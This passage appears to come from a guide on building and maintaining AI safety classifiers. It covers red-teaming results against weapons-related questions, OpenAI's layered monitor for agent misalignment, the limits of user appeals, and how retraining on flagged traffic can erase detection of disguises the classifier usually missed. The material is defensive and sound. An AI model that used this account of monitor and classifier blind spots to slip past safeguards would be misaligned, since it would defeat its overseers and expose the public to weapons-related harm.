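Users trying to get past the classifier will change their prompts, and only red-teaming tests for that. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid people to look for attacks that worked across eight questions about weapons. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, these red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in the production system, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the questions. But a paid programme can miss attacks. On an earlier version of the system, no attack from the programme got fully detailed answers to all the questions, but expert red-teamers working outside it found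 attacks that worked broadly.

OpenAI combines similar methods to test the system that monitors its own AI agents for misbehaviour by the models rather than misuse by customers. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer is activation probes, followed by language models, automated investigations and human responders. The company tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming. The audits and red-teaming are important because recorded incidents include only what somebody noticed, a limit they share with reviews of flagged requests.

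Once the classifier starts blocking requests, user appeals provide another source of labels and help developers find patterns of over-flagging. For example, if 40 appeals in a week come from people patching their own software, the developer should add a separate category for them to the policy and the test set.

Appeals are a poor measure of how often the classifier is wrong. In the worked example, the classifier wrongly blocks 3,150 requests and rightly blocks 8,025. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second appeal, about two-thirds of the appeals will be justified, although only 28% of the blocks are mistakes. These appeal rates are invented, and a developer usually won't know the real ones. Appeals also can't be used to measure misses, because users who get a harmful answer have no reason to appeal.

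### Retraining on flagged traffic

Deployed classifiers need retraining as attacks and products change. Flagged traffic is a convenient source of data because people have often reviewed it already, but relying on it makes the accuracy of a request's label depend on whether the classifier flagged it. If the developer adds the reviewed flags to the training data and treats everything else as benign, each harmful request the classifier missed is labeled benign in the next round of training.

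Suppose the classifier catches 30% of the requests that use a certain disguise, so 30% of them are labelled harmful in the new training data and 70% benign. A new classifier that learns to recognise the disguise will score all of them about 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, it will catch none, and all of them will be labelled benign in the next round. If the first classifier had caught 70%, the second would score them all about 0.70 and catch every one. Repeated retraining therefore improves detection of disguises the classifier usually caught, but eliminates detection of those it usually missed.

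The usual metrics won't show the decline. Reviewers see only flagged traffic, so precision can rise while the classifier misses a whole kind of disguise. A test set made from the same reviewed traffic contains the same false benign labels, so the second classifier would appear to have improved.

False alarms can also reinforce themselves if nobody reviews the flags. If a developer trains on the classifier's own verdicts, any kind of harmless request that the classifier consistently flags will keep its harmful label. The same thing happens if the original judge or the reviewers have the classifier's score when they relabel requests.

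Blocking also changes what data can be collected. If the system repeatedly refuses defenders' questions, they may ask them elsewhere, leaving fewer benign sensitive requests to learn from. When the system blocks the first message of a conversation, nobody sees whether the next message would have made the user's purpose clear.

To break the loop, reviewers have to label some unflagged requests in every round, each selected with a known probability. As in the audit, random sampling alone would find too few misses, so reviewers should concentrate on suspicious requests, including those just below the threshold, and label a smaller share of the rest. The residual correction can then weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability, with the same caution as before about very large weights.

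The developer should test both the retrained classifier and the old one on two test sets. A fixed set that is never used in training shows whether the retrained classifier can still detect older attacks, and a fresh set from current traffic shows how well it handles new ones. If detection drops on the fresh set for both classifiers, the traffic has probably become harder to classify, but if it drops only for the retrained one, the retraining is the more likely cause.
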